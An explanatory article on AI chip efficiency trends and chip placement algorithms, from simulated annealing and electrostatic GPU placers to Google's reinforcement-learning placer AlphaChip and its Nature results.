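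Memory often limits a chip's performance. A chip running a language model has to read all of the model's weights to produce each new word or word fragment, so its arithmetic units may sit idle while they wait for data. Epoch AI found that memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, doubled every 4.1 years, while arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3 years. Peak arithmetic speed may understate recent progress, however. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that the capacity of AI chips to run agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps) grew 4.6x in a year, while their 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6x. The index used to measure agent capacity includes memory and communication between chips.

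Several of the past gains cannot be repeated. Instruction overhead is down to about 11% on current GPUs, so eliminating it would gain only about 1.1x. Going from 4-bit to 1-bit numbers allows two more halvings. Dally says the next steps will be harder than the early ones, though he thinks cleverer coding could bring the average below one bit per number. Adding more dies still raises performance, but each one adds cost and uses more power. In 2024 he expected a combined 10x gain in efficiency from better number formats, sparsity and data movement, and another 10–100x from smaller, more specialised models.

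### Performance per watt and per dollar

Independent estimates of growth are lower than Huang's law but still high. Epoch AI finds that the speed of AI hardware in 16-bit arithmetic grew by 36% a year, doubling every 2.3 years, which would be about 40x over twelve years. An earlier Epoch AI analysis put growth in raw operations at about 20% a year, before counting gains from tensor cores and lower precision.

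The energy efficiency of leading chips has improved by about 40% a year, according to Rahman's (2024) report for Epoch AI, *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*. Dally's numbers are consistent with this once adjusted for number format and sparsity. Dividing his 1,250x gain by 8 for the shorter number formats and by 2 for sparsity leaves 78x in twelve years, or about 44% a year.

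Performance per dollar rose by about 49% a year between 2023 and 2025 (uncertainty range 36–66%), according to Epoch AI, which weighted each chip by how much buyers spent on it and each operation by its number of bits. There was almost no improvement until mid-2024, after which performance per dollar roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 but does about 200 times as much bit-weighted work, which gives it 37 times the performance per dollar. These figures use peak speeds, and the prices for Google's and Amazon's chips are closer to production cost than to what an outside buyer would pay.

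### How much room physics leaves

Every time a conventional chip switches a transistor or charges a wire, it turns the stored energy into heat. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how small this loss could become. CMOS is the standard type of circuit, built from pairs of n-type and p-type transistors. They wrote the energy of one 4-bit operation as

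$$E = Q_S N_T + C_L L N V^2.$$

The first term covers transistors, where $Q_S$ is the energy lost per switch and $N_T$ is the number of switches per operation. Thermodynamics requires at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules to erase one bit at room temperature, and reliable operation takes ten to a hundred times more. The team allowed for 30 to 3,000 switches per operation because a 4-bit multiplier alone needs about 300 transistors, perhaps a tenth of which switch each time, and control circuits add more.

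The second term is for wires. $C_L$ is the capacitance per metre of wire, $L$ the average length of a wire, $N$ the number of wires charged per operation, and $V$ the voltage. The capacitance per metre has barely changed since 2007. They allowed $V$ to range from 0.1 to 0.6 volts, compared with about 0.7 today. They went no lower because at very low voltages leakage wastes more energy than the lower voltage saves.

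Drawing random values from all these ranges gave a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of the H100 after adjusting for its 16-bit numbers. The uncertainty is large, with one standard deviation covering roughly 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency. If efficiency keeps growing by 40% a year, chips would use up the 200-fold room for improvement about 16 years after the H100, in the late 2030s.

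The estimate is generous in that it includes only the short wires inside an arithmetic unit and ignores the energy of moving data to and from memory. It also applies only to digital chips that keep memory and logic apart and lose the energy of every switch. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) gives a target of 1–100 femtojoules (thousandths of a picojoule) per operation for other approaches, such as analog circuits that multiply inside the memory. That is 100 to 10,000 times less than whole systems use today.

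In *AI+HW 2035*, Chen, Cong and colleagues (2026) set a goal of 1,000x better efficiency within ten years. That is about five times the central estimate of the physical limit for conventional chips, so reaching it would require either unconventional hardware or models that need less computation. They count on both. They also count on stacking memory directly on the processors, because moving data now takes more energy than computing with it.

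### What a better layout can change

Number formats, complex instructions and sparsity are architectural choices that engineers make before a netlist exists. Placing the components differently cannot turn a 32-bit multiplier into a 4-bit one. Together, the three choices account for 800x of Dally's 4,800x. Automated search can help with architecture too, but that is a separate problem from arranging blocks and wires.

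Dally's table does not list layout separately. Most of its effect is included in the process factor, since a finished chip's performance per watt depends partly on how well its engineers arranged it. In the formula above, manufacturing largely determines $C_L$, architecture determines most of $N$, and layout influences $L$. If wires and repeaters use 30–60% of a chip's energy, as Markov estimated, then a layout that shortened every wire by 10% would save roughly 3–6% of the chip's energy.

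Layout can also affect the voltage a chip needs. If signals arrive with time to spare, designers can lower the voltage until the signals just meet their timing requirements, or keep the voltage and raise the clock speed. Because switching energy depends on the square of the voltage, lowering the voltage by 5% saves almost 10% of that energy. A more compact layout also leaves room for more arithmetic units on the same die.

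The two overlap in data movement. As in Dally's earlier example, nearly all the energy used to read a large on-chip memory goes into the wires. By his rule of thumb, reading a 32-bit number takes 640 picojoules from a separate memory chip, compared with about 50 from a large memory on the same chip. Architects decide how much memory sits near each unit, and software determines how often data must travel further. Layout determines how far data travels across the chip, but it does little to reduce the 640 picojoules needed to read from a separate one.

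## How were chips placed before machine learning?

Placement software has long relied on two methods, neither of which learns from earlier designs. Simulated annealing makes random changes to a layout, keeping those that improve it and occasionally accepting one that makes it worse. It still works well for a few hundred macros. Analytical placement describes the layout with a smooth formula and uses the formula's slope to move all the components at once. It can handle millions of standard cells, and the newest placers still build on it.

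### Why programs can't find the best layout

A placement program receives a netlist and the outline of a block, and must assign every component a position. Components must not overlap, the wires should be short, and no region may become so dense that the router runs out of tracks. These goals conflict, since the wires would be shortest if all the components were piled on one spot.

A chip has too many possible layouts to try them all. Ariane, an open-source processor core that researchers often use as a test circuit, has 133 memory macros of the same size. Even if an engineer fixed 133 slots for them in advance, there would be 133! (about 10²²⁶) ways to assign macros to slots, ignoring the roughly 100,000 standard cells. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2025) note in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* that macro placement is NP-hard, which means that nobody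 knows an algorithm that always finds the best layout in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of macros. In practice, programs look for a good layout without knowing how far it is from the best one.

Most programs place standard cells in three steps. Global placement finds rough positions and allows some overlap. Legalisation shifts each cell to a free slot in a row, and detailed placement swaps neighbouring cells to shorten the wires a little more. Engineers often place the macros by hand, which took the experts in Cheng and colleagues' study less than 12 hours per circuit.

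### Simulated annealing

Annealing a metal means cooling it slowly so that its atoms settle into a low-energy arrangement. The placement version starts from some layout, computes its cost, makes a random change and computes the cost again. If the cost fell, the program keeps the change. If the cost rose by Δ, the program keeps the change with probability

$$e^{-\Delta/T},$$

where T is a number called the temperature. At T = 0.005, the program accepts a rise of 0.01 with probability e⁻², or about 13.5% of the time. It accepts a rise of 0.001 about 82% of the time, and a rise of 0.05 almost never.

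Accepting some bad changes lets the search leave a layout that no single change would improve. For example, exchanging two groups of macros may shorten the wires overall even though the first few swaps lengthen them.

Cheng and colleagues, who used annealing as a yardstick for Google's reinforcement-learning placer, published all their settings. Their program places macros on a grid and picks one of five moves at random:

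- Swap exchanges two macros.
- Shift moves a macro to a neighbouring grid position.
- Move puts a macro somewhere else on the grid.
- Shuffle permutes several macros.
- Flip mirrors a macro in place, which changes where its pins are.

The first four moves have a probability of 24% each, and flip has 4%. The proxy cost is the wirelength plus half the density score and half the congestion score. It was around 1 for most layouts, so a rise of 0.01 makes a layout about 1% worse. To save time, the program groups the standard cells into several hundred or more clusters and repositions the clusters only after every two to five moves per macro.

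The temperature starts at 0.005 and falls by a constant factor per iteration until it reaches 10⁻⁸. For Ariane, with 18,000 iterations, the temperature halves about every 950 iterations. A tenth of the way through the run, the chance of accepting a rise of 0.01 has dropped from 13.5% to 0.06%, and by the end the program accepts almost only improvements. Each iteration makes 20 moves per macro, so the full run makes about 48 million moves and takes roughly 11 hours on an Intel server.

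Because the moves are random, some runs end with much better layouts than others. The simple remedy is to start many runs and keep the best, as the team's earlier study did with 320 independent runs per circuit. The newer version uses a scheme from 1994 called "go with the winners". It starts 80 runs and pauses them nine times. At each pause, the program picks the eight layouts with the lowest cost and replaces all 80 with ten copies of each. The copies then diverge because each run draws its own random numbers. This shifts computing time from poor layouts to promising ones. With a quarter of the processors, the new version reached a lower cost on two of three circuits, by up to 26%. The risk is that most of the runs will copy a layout that looks good early but can't be improved much further.

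Other annealers avoid overlaps by storing the macros' relative positions. *Hier-RTLMP* (2023), a macro placer for large blocks, uses a "sequence pair", which is two orderings of the same macros. If macro A comes before macro B in both orderings, A goes to the left of B. If A comes first in only one, A goes above or below B, depending on which ordering. The program then packs the macros as tightly as these relations allow, without overlaps. Swapping two side-by-side macros in one ordering places one above the other. The cost function penalizes packings that extend beyond the block's outline.

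Annealing becomes too slow for large numbers of components. Cheng and colleagues' settings amount to 360,000 moves per macro in each run. With as many moves per component, made at the same speed, a run with a million standard cells would take more than nine years. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2013) write in *FFTPL* that annealing produces good layouts but takes a long time to run. Partitioning was its first successor. It divides the circuit into two halves with as few nets as possible between them, then keeps dividing each half the same way, so a bad early cut does lasting damage to the layout. Zhang and Sapatnekar (2025) write in *Accelerating Electrostatics-based Global Placement with Enhanced FFT Computation* that analytical placers have now largely displaced both annealing and partitioning.

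### Placing cells as electric charges

An analytical placer treats the positions of all the cells as variables in one formula. It uses the gradient to find the direction in which the formula's value falls fastest, then moves every cell a small step that way. Each iteration therefore moves millions of cells, and about a thousand iterations are enough.

This needs a formula with a useful gradient, and half-perimeter wirelength (HPWL) doesn't have one. Only the outermost pins of a net affect it, so a pin in the middle gets no signal about where to go. Placers use a smooth substitute, the weighted-average wirelength. For the horizontal direction of one net with pins at $x_i$, it is

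$$\frac{\sum_i x_i e^{x_i/\gamma}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/\gamma}} - \frac{\sum_i x_i e^{-x_i/\gamma}}{\sum_i e^{-x_i/\gamma}}.$$

The first fraction is an average weighted towards the rightmost pins, and the second is weighted towards the leftmost ones. For three pins at 0, 1 and 3, the true extent is 3, and the formula gives 2.28 with γ = 1 and 2.98 with γ = 0.25. A larger γ makes the formula smoother but less accurate, so placers start with a large value and reduce it as the cells approach their final positions.

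Minimizing wirelength alone would pull all the cells into a heap, so something has to push them apart. Lu and colleagues treated each cell as a positive electric charge equal to its area, so that cells repel each other and move out of crowded regions. The program also subtracts the average charge, which makes empty regions negative and therefore attractive.

The program divides the block into a grid of up to 1,024 × 1,024 bins and adds up the charge density ρ in each. The electric potential ψ then follows from Poisson's equation,

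$$\frac{\partial^2 \psi}{\partial x^2} + \frac{\partial^2 \psi}{\partial y^2} = -\rho.$$

The force on a cell is its charge times the downhill slope of ψ. At the edge of the block, the program sets the outward force to zero so that cells stay inside.

Poisson's equation is easy to solve for waves. Differentiating a cosine wave twice only multiplies it by minus its frequency squared. If the density is a sum of cosine waves with coefficients $a_{uv}$ and frequencies $w_u$ and $w_v$, then each wave in the potential has the coefficient

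$$\frac{a_{uv}}{w_u^2 + w_v^2}.$$

The fast Fourier transform (FFT), a standard algorithm for splitting data into waves, converts the density into coefficients and converts the result back. On a 1,024 × 1,024 grid, this takes on the order of 10⁷ operations per iteration, compared with about 10¹² for calculating the effect of every bin on every other.

Dividing by the squared frequency strengthens broad variations in density relative to fine ones, so cells in a crowded corner move towards free space on the far side of the block. Some earlier placers used density penalties that depended only on nearby bins, and these could take more iterations to spread the cells.

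The complete objective is

$$f = W + \lambda N,$$

where W is the smooth wirelength, N is the total potential energy, and λ sets how much spreading matters. A run of Lu and colleagues' placer goes as follows:

1. The program first minimises a simple version of wirelength, which leaves the cells in overlapping clumps. It adds unconnected filler cells to take up spare area, because otherwise the charges would spread the real cells more thinly than necessary.
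2. In each iteration it computes the density, the potential and the combined gradient, and moves every cell.
3. It then adjusts λ. As long as the wirelength holds steady, λ grows by 10% per iteration, and if the wirelength jumps, λ shrinks.
4. It stops when the excess area in overfull bins is at most 10% of the total cell area, removes the fillers, and hands the layout over for legalisation.

On eight contest circuits with 211,000 to 2.2 million cells, the wires were on average 3.6% to 13.6% shorter than those of five earlier placers. One of the five, FastPlace, was four times as fast but produced wires about 5% longer.

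The same group's next placer, ePlace, kept the electrostatic model but switched to Nesterov's method, which continues some way in the direction of the previous step and then corrects course using the gradient at that point. The step length is the distance between two recent positions divided by the change in gradient between them, so steps become short where the gradient changes quickly. ePlace therefore doesn't need a separate search for a good step length.

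RePlAce, published in 2018, refined ePlace. OpenROAD, an open-source set of chip design tools, bases its current placer on RePlAce, according to its *Global Placement* documentation. In Cheng and colleagues' tests on BlackParrot, a processor with 220 macros and about 700,000 cells, RePlAce took 19 minutes on one processor thread, while annealing took 11 hours on 80 threads.

### Placement on graphics processors

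Analytical placement adjusts millions of cell positions step by step to reduce wirelength and crowding, much as training a neural network adjusts millions of weights to reduce a measure of error. *Machine Learning for Electronic Design Automation* (2021), a survey, credits Lin and colleagues with exploiting this similarity in *DREAMPlace*. They wrote the electrostatic method as a program for PyTorch, a software library for training neural networks that already runs well on GPUs, and wrote their own GPU code only for the heaviest calculations, wirelength and density. DREAMPlace performed global placement about 40 times as fast as RePlAce on a multi-core processor, with no loss of quality. It uses machine learning software to solve the same equations faster, but contains no trained model.

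*Xplace*, by Liu, Fu and colleagues, roughly doubled the speed again. Launching an operation on the GPU often takes longer than the operation itself, so they combined operations and derived the gradients by hand instead of having PyTorch do it. They also found that the density force has little effect at the start of a run, so they computed it only once every 20 iterations while it was below 1% of the wirelength force.

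The largest of the eight contest circuits, with 2.2 million cells, shows how far the method has come:

| Placer | Hardware | Global placement | Whole placement | HPWL (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFTPL (2013) | one processor thread | not given | 165 minutes | 806 |
| DREAMPlace | one GPU | 13.6 seconds | 151 seconds | 744 |
| Xplace | one GPU | 11.8 seconds | 116 seconds | 742 |

Global placement now takes only a tenth of the total time in this case, and the rest goes to reading files, legalisation and detailed placement. Making global placement twice as fast would save about six seconds.

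With speed no longer the main problem, researchers have turned to what the placer optimises. When Liu and colleagues routed layouts that Xplace had optimised for wirelength alone, the wiring broke the factory's rules in an average of 197,000 places per circuit. A version that also reduced congestion averaged 32,000 violations, with practically the same wire length. A single circuit accounts for most of this difference, and without it violations fall by only about a quarter.

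Other researchers have changed the wirelength formula or added to it:

- *DiffRMST* (2026) replaces HPWL with the length of the shortest tree of horizontal and vertical connections between a net's pins. HPWL is often too low for nets with many pins.
- *Timing-Driven Global Placement by Efficient Critical Path Extraction* (2025) adds an attraction between pairs of pins to DREAMPlace, with the aim of improving timing.
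- *DG-RePlAce* (2024) takes into account how data flows through machine-learning chips. Its layouts have 10% less routed wire than RePlAce's and 7% less than DREAMPlace's.
- *GRADPlace* (2026) reuses the electrostatic mathematics for routing, with a potential computed from the estimated paths of the wires.

Chip companies have been slow to adopt GPU placers. *C3PO*, a paper from Nvidia by Lu, Hsiao and colleagues, attributes the "extremely limited industrial adoption" to finished layouts with worse power, performance and area than commercial tools produce. The developers describe C3PO, which optimises timing, routability and wirelength together, as the first GPU placer of commercial quality.

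### Placing macros and cells together

The traditional approach is to place the macros first and then fit the standard cells around them. This fixes the macros before anyone knows where the cells should go. An electrostatic placer can avoid this problem by treating each macro as a very large charge and moving the macros and cells at the same time.

Many components still overlap slightly after global placement, and removing these overlaps, called legalisation, is the difficult part. A standard cell only needs to move slightly, but moving a macro may displace thousands of cells and make the wires much longer.

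Cadence, one of the main suppliers of EDA software, has included a concurrent macro placer in its place-and-route program Innovus since 2019. It extends the engine that Innovus already used for standard cells, so that macros and standard cells are placed together. According to SemiWiki, a trade publication, macros can sit anywhere in the block instead of lining its edges, which gives the optimiser more freedom. Cadence developed the placer partly because blocks had come to contain too many macros to arrange comfortably by hand. SemiWiki reported a Broadcom example with 623 macros among 6.6 million components. After placing macros and cells together, the software legalises and refines the macros, lays the power wiring, and then places the standard cells again in an incremental pass.

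Early users were pleased with the automation. In comments collected by DeepChip (2020), one engineer said that it saved the time of placing macros by hand, but that the result needed several rounds of tuning.

Cheng and colleagues ran Cadence's placer with default settings on BlackParrot, which took 20 minutes on eight threads. The finished layout had 20% less wire than the annealed one and about an eighth of the total negative slack (TNS). The annealed chip was slower even though its proxy cost was better, 0.88 against 1.02. On the much smaller Ariane, in the same 45-nanometre process, the annealed layout had 2% less wire than Cadence's.

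In *AutoDMP*, Agnesina, Rajvanshi and colleagues (2023) at Nvidia developed a concurrent placer based on DREAMPlace. They had found that DREAMPlace's results depended heavily on its settings. Among those they tested, the upper limit on how fast λ grows had by far the largest effect, and with some optimiser settings more than half of the runs failed to converge. All components begin at one spot, the macros move away first, and the cells then arrange themselves around the macros. Changing the starting spot can also produce a completely different layout.

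AutoDMP exploits this sensitivity by trying many settings automatically. It varies 16 of them, including the starting point and the width of a temporary margin around each macro. Removing the margin before legalisation leaves the macros room to move. Each trial places the whole circuit and scores the result on estimated wirelength, density and congestion. A statistical model then sorts the trials into good and poor ones and chooses the next settings by favouring values that are common among the good trials and rare among the poor ones.

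After 1,000 trials, the program discards every layout that another one beats on all three scores. It sorts the remaining layouts into five groups of similar ones and sends one from each group through Innovus for routing and optimisation. The team reported the best of the five, either keeping only the macro positions or keeping the cell positions as well:

| Circuit | Innovus alone | AutoDMP, macros only | AutoDMP, macros and cells |
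|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane, 769 MHz | 4.10 m of wire, TNS −102 ns | 3.92 m, −97 ns | 3.94 m, −34 ns |
| BlackParrot, 357 MHz | 22.3 m, −70 ns | 22.3 m, about 0 | 22.1 m, 0 |
| MemPool Group, 333 MHz | 110.6 m, −3,596 ns | 111.0 m, −2,913 ns | 112.0 m, −4,708 ns |

These are post-route results, but the comparison gives AutoDMP an advantage, because Innovus placed the macros once with a standard script while AutoDMP had five attempts to choose from. Innovus also placed macros and cells in sequence. The wire lengths differ by less than 5%, and the clearest gains are in timing, which the search did not measure. Agnesina and colleagues suggest that the less dense layouts gave Innovus more room to enlarge gates and insert repeaters, and they warn against reading the table as a comparison with the commercial tool.

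The search took between 80 minutes and three and a half hours on a workstation with four GPUs. For MemPool Group, a cluster of processor cores with 2.7 million cells, the search took about a tenth of the time Innovus then needed to finish the layout.

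## How does reinforcement learning place the blocks of a chip?

Annealing and analytical placement start from scratch on every new circuit. Google's reinforcement-learning method, now called AlphaChip, is meant to improve as it trains on more circuits. A neural network places the macros on a grid one at a time, a simpler program fills in the standard cells, and the layout gets a score. The network learns which positions lead to good scores. Google's researchers say that after training on 20 circuits, it can lay out a new one in under six hours, with results that match or beat those of human engineers. Google has used AlphaChip's layouts in several generations of its AI chips.

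*Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a preprint, first described the method. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues published the full account and main results in *Nature* as *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021). The slowdown of Moore's law was part of the motivation. In *Chip Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Goldie and Mirhoseini wrote that the world is moving towards specialised chips as scaling slows, but that each chip takes years to design. In 2022, Google released an open-source version, Circuit Training, which differs from the published method in some details.

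### Turning a circuit into a game

Before the game starts, the program simplifies the circuit. A tool called hMETIS groups millions of standard cells into a few thousand clusters, cutting as few nets as possible. The program then treats every wire that leaves a cluster as if it started at the cluster's centre.

This step originally also used rough cell positions from synthesis to balance the sizes of the clusters. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) report in *That Chip Has Sailed* that they have since dropped this from production. In their test on one block of a TPU (Tensor Processing Unit, Google's AI chip), leaving it out shortened the wires by 0.8% and made the total negative slack (TNS) about 5% worse. They consider this no loss, which is reasonable, but the test covered only one block.

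Next, the program divides the block into a grid of at most 128 by 128 cells, choosing the numbers of rows and columns that waste the least space. On average, it chooses about 30 of each. Google's version of Ariane, the processor core with 133 macros, is about 357 micrometres on each side and has 35 columns and 33 rows, according to *Our Progress*, a log by the research institute TILOS of its work on reproducing the method. Each cell is therefore roughly 10 by 11 micrometres.

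The network places the largest macros first, because a large macro is hard to fit in late. Macros of equal size follow the order of their connections in the circuit, which may help the network put connected macros near each other. Mirhoseini and colleagues could have let the network choose the order too, but that would have made the problem much harder.

### How the network chooses a position

The network receives the circuit as a graph whose nodes are the macros and clusters and whose edges show how closely they are connected. In the Nature version, an edge's weight depends on how many registers (storage elements) a signal passes through between the two nodes. The weight is 1 with no registers and halves with each one, and nodes more than four registers apart have no edge. Pairs that have to exchange signals within a clock tick or two therefore get the most weight. Cheng and colleagues found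 that the released code uses only direct connections.

A graph neural network then turns each node into a list of 32 numbers that summarises it. The list starts from the node's type, width, height and position. The network then repeats two updates:

$$e_{ij} = \text{fc}(v_i, v_j, w_{ij}), \qquad v_i = \text{mean of } e_{ij} \text{ over the neighbours } j$$

Here $v_i$ is the list for node $i$, $e_{ij}$ is a similar list for the edge between nodes $i$ and $j$, and $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection. The function fc is a small trained layer that takes 65 numbers (32 + 32 + 1) and returns 32. After one round, a node's list reflects its direct neighbours, and after two it also reflects their neighbours. Macros on the same data path end up with similar lists, and Mirhoseini and colleagues suggest this is why the trained network tends to put them close together.

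The network combines the summary of the whole graph, the list for the macro it has to place, and general facts such as the number of wires and the routing capacity. Five more layers, called the policy, expand this into a 128 × 128 map with a probability for every grid cell.

Many of those cells are illegal. Before each move, the program computes a mask, a map of zeros and ones that marks where the macro's centre could go without overlapping another macro or pushing the density above a limit. It multiplies the policy's map by the mask, rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, and uses them to pick a cell at random. If the policy gives three cells probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the mask rules out the first, the other two get 0.6 and 0.4. The mask also blocks off the part of the map that a smaller grid doesn't use. Ariane's grid uses only 1,155 of the 16,384 positions.

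The mask is the main reason for placing macros one at a time. Mirhoseini and colleagues point out that a layout could be chosen in a single decision, but that a sequence makes the constraints easier to enforce. Early macros can still leave no legal position for a later one. The released code then ends the attempt with a fixed penalty, which Google changed from −1 to −4 between the two versions that Cheng and colleagues studied. Finished layouts of Ariane score around −0.8, so an attempt that ends with the −4 penalty scores far worse.

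### Scoring a finished layout

After placing all the macros, the program places the clusters with a force-directed method related to the electrostatic placers. Connected clusters pull on each other like springs, with a force proportional to the connection's weight times the distance, and overlapping clusters push each other apart. The program moves each cluster a little in the direction of the total force on it and limits the size of each move to prevent oscillation. Goldie and colleagues now recommend DREAMPlace for this step because it gives better results.

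The ideal score would be the power, performance and area (PPA) reported by a commercial EDA tool. But evaluating one layout that way can take up to 72 hours, and reinforcement learning needs tens of thousands of layouts. Mirhoseini and colleagues therefore wanted a score that a computer can work out in milliseconds, and used a proxy cost:

$$\text{proxy cost} = \text{wirelength} + 0.5 \times \text{density} + 0.5 \times \text{congestion}$$

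The reward is the negative of the proxy cost, which combines wirelength, density and congestion. Wirelength is the half-perimeter wirelength (HPWL) of all the nets, scaled to a small number. Density measures how full the grid cells are. To estimate congestion, the program assumes a simple path for each net, calculates the share of wiring tracks used in each grid cell, and averages this share over the most crowded 10% of cells.

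Google's published reference result for Ariane has a wirelength of 0.098, a density of 0.511 and a congestion of 0.868. The proxy cost is

$$0.098 + 0.5 \times (0.511 + 0.868) \approx 0.787.$$

The Ariane runs in Google Research's *Circuit Training* documentation, which started from an untrained network, had slightly higher values that add up to about 0.835. Such numbers can be compared only between layouts of the same block.

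The weights strongly affect the cost, and Google has used several. Mirhoseini and colleagues give 0.01 for both density and congestion. According to slides from the University of California San Diego (UCSD), the released code had 1.0 for density and 0.5 for congestion, and a Google engineer later suggested 0.5 for both. With both weights at 0.5, wirelength contributes only about 12% of Ariane's cost, so cutting congestion by 10% lowers the cost far more than cutting wirelength by 10%. With both at 0.01, wirelength would contribute about 88% for the same layout. Mirhoseini and colleagues also tried different congestion weights on one TPU block. Higher weights reduced congestion up to a point but lengthened the wires. A weight of 0.1 gave the best compromise and also improved timing.

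### Learning from one score per layout

The network receives a reward of zero after every move except the last, so for Ariane it has to learn about 133 decisions, some good and some bad, from a single number.

A second output of the network, the value estimate, makes this easier. It predicts the final reward from a half-finished layout. If the prediction was −0.85 and the layout scores −0.80, the moves made from that point went better than expected by 0.05. This difference is called the advantage, $\hat{A}$. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then adjusts the network to increase

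$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(r\hat{A},\ \text{clip}(r, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}\right)\right],$$

where $r$ is the new probability of the move divided by the old one, and clip keeps $r$ between the two limits. Suppose the policy had chosen a grid cell with a probability of 10% and the advantage was positive. Raising the probability increases the first term, but with ε = 0.2 there is nothing more to gain above 12%. One lucky layout can therefore change the policy only slightly.

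Goldie and colleagues report that the Nature runs used 512 parallel processes to play the game and 16 GPUs to update the network. Training stops when two hours pass without an improvement of at least 0.5%. The result depends little on chance, at least on Ariane, where the costs of eight runs with different random seeds had a standard deviation of 0.0022.

### What pre-training is meant to buy

The network can learn to place a circuit from scratch, starting with random weights and training on that circuit alone. Used this way, the method is another slow search, like annealing. Its distinctive feature is pre-training on other circuits. Google pre-trained the network for 48 hours on up to 20 TPU blocks, including memory controllers, network blocks and computing cores. The trained network can then place a new block in under a second without further training (zero-shot), or train on the new block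 for a few more hours (fine-tuning).

Mirhoseini and colleagues needed a neural network architecture that could apply what it learned on some circuits to others. Testing candidates with full reinforcement learning would have taken too much computation, so they trained them on an easier task, predicting the wirelength and congestion of existing layouts. The training data was 10,000 layouts of five TPU blocks, of varying quality. They then built the policy on the architecture that predicted well on unfamiliar circuits.

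Pre-training saved time in the experiments. On Ariane, an untrained network took 48 hours to approach the result a pre-trained one reached in six. On the other test blocks, 12 hours of fine-tuning gave a lower placement cost than 24 hours of training from scratch. Pre-training on more blocks also helped. A network trained on two blocks soon began to overfit to them and got worse on a new one, while a network trained on 20 took longer to overfit and ended with better layouts. Guadarrama, one of the Google engineers behind the open-source version, says in his slides that pre-training cuts the work on a new circuit from tens of thousands of iterations to hundreds.

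The compute needed for pre-training looks modest for a company with many blocks to place. Pre-training on 20 blocks took 20 machines 48 hours, or 960 machine-hours. Fine-tuning takes 16 machines up to six hours per block, or up to 96 machine-hours. If a run from scratch needs the same 16 machines for 48 hours, it uses 768 machine-hours, so pre-training saves compute overall by the second block.

It is less clear whether pre-training also leads to better final layouts. The experiments above measured the proxy cost, and the paper's main results don't include a network trained from scratch. Cheng and colleagues quote a 2022 note in Google's own documentation saying that training from scratch on Ariane had matched or beaten the paper's fine-tuned result. Pre-training seems to have mainly improved speed, at least on that circuit.

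A pre-trained network arranges the macros in a ring and leaves the middle free for standard cells, which shortens the wires. It does this on circuits it has never seen, while a network that starts from scratch needs many hours to learn this arrangement.

### The results in Nature

The main test used five TPU blocks that were not in the network's pre-training data, each with up to a few hundred macros and millions of standard cells. Google didn't disclose what the blocks do. The researchers compared the fine-tuned network with the analytical placer RePlAce and with the layouts that Google's engineers made for the previous TPU. A commercial tool then placed the standard cells around each set of macros and measured the result. Each entry below gives the results for RePlAce, the engineers and Google's method, in that order, and lower is better.

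| Block | WNS (ps) | TNS (ns) | Power (W) | Wire (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 374 / 136 / 84 | 233.7 / 47.6 / 23.3 | 3.70 / 3.74 / 3.59 | 52.1 / 51.1 / 51.3 |
| 2 | 97 / 75 / 59 | 6.6 / 98.1 / 170 | 3.52 / 3.56 / 3.13 | 61.1 / 62.9 / 59.1 |
| 3 | 193 / 18 / 11 | 3.9 / 0.2 / 2.2 | 1.36 / 1.42 / 1.38 | 18.8 / 20.7 / 20.8 |
| 4 | 58 / 58 / 52 | 11.2 / 17.9 / 0.7 | 2.21 / 2.17 / 2.21 | 27.4 / 29.2 / 28.5 |
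| 5 | 156 / 107 / 68 | 254.6 / 97.2 / 141 | 3.24 / 3.23 / 3.28 | 31.8 / 38.0 / 36.6 |

Mirhoseini and colleagues conclude that their method matches or beats the engineers on all key metrics. Its worst negative slack was the smallest on every block, but its total negative slack was larger than the engineers' on three of the five. Across the five blocks, it used 3.8% less power and 2.8% less wire than the engineers' layouts. Much of the power reduction came from block 2, which was also 16% smaller, and the reduction on the other four together was about 1%. It is probably fairest to call the layouts comparable to the engineers', with better worst-case timing.

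RePlAce produced the shortest wires on three blocks and ran in under an hour on one processor. But the researchers call its layouts of blocks 1, 2 and 3 unusable because the worst slack was too far above 150 picoseconds or the congestion was over 1%, and later steps can't repair those problems.

The tool produced these results after a global routing pass but before it had built the clock tree or drawn the detailed wires. In Chen and Han's test of 200 placements, timing measured before the clock tree was built hardly predicted the final WNS, though the early routing pass may make Google's numbers more reliable. The comparison with the engineers is also slightly uneven, since the TPU team supplied its own measurements and may have used a different version of the tool.

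The paper also compares the method with simulated annealing, which produced 14.4% more wirelength and 24.1% more congestion on average despite using more computing time. That annealer was simpler than the one Cheng and colleagues built later.

The "six hours" covers only fine-tuning, not the 48 hours of pre-training or, for the first chip, a final round of annealing that adjusted the macros' orientation and shortened the wires by another 1.07%. With annealing, a production run took about eight hours. Google later replaced the annealing with a step that takes a few minutes. The engineers' layouts took weeks or months, so the method is much faster either way.

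### The addendum and the use in Google's chips

After outside criticism, Nature put an editor's note on the paper in September 2023 and began a second review, which ended in April 2024. In an email that Goldie and colleagues quote, an editor told them that little in the paper needed correcting. In September 2024 the journal published an addendum by the original authors and removed the note.

The addendum gives more detail on the method and its use. On the same day, Google DeepMind introduced the name AlphaChip in *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* and released the weights of a pre-trained network. The network had trained on 20 TPU blocks, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip*. Outside researchers could then fine-tune it instead of training their own.

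The 2021 paper already reported that AlphaChip layouts were in the tape-out of a recent TPU. Goldie and colleagues give dates and numbers for later chips, and The Decoder reports DeepMind's figures for the wires:

| Chip | Date | AlphaChip layouts | Wire length vs engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v5e | August 2020 | 10 | −3.2% |
| TPU v5p | September 2021 | 15 | not given |
| Trillium (6th-generation TPU) | October 2022 | 25 | −6.2% |
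| Axion (general-purpose processor) | March 2024 | 7 | not given |

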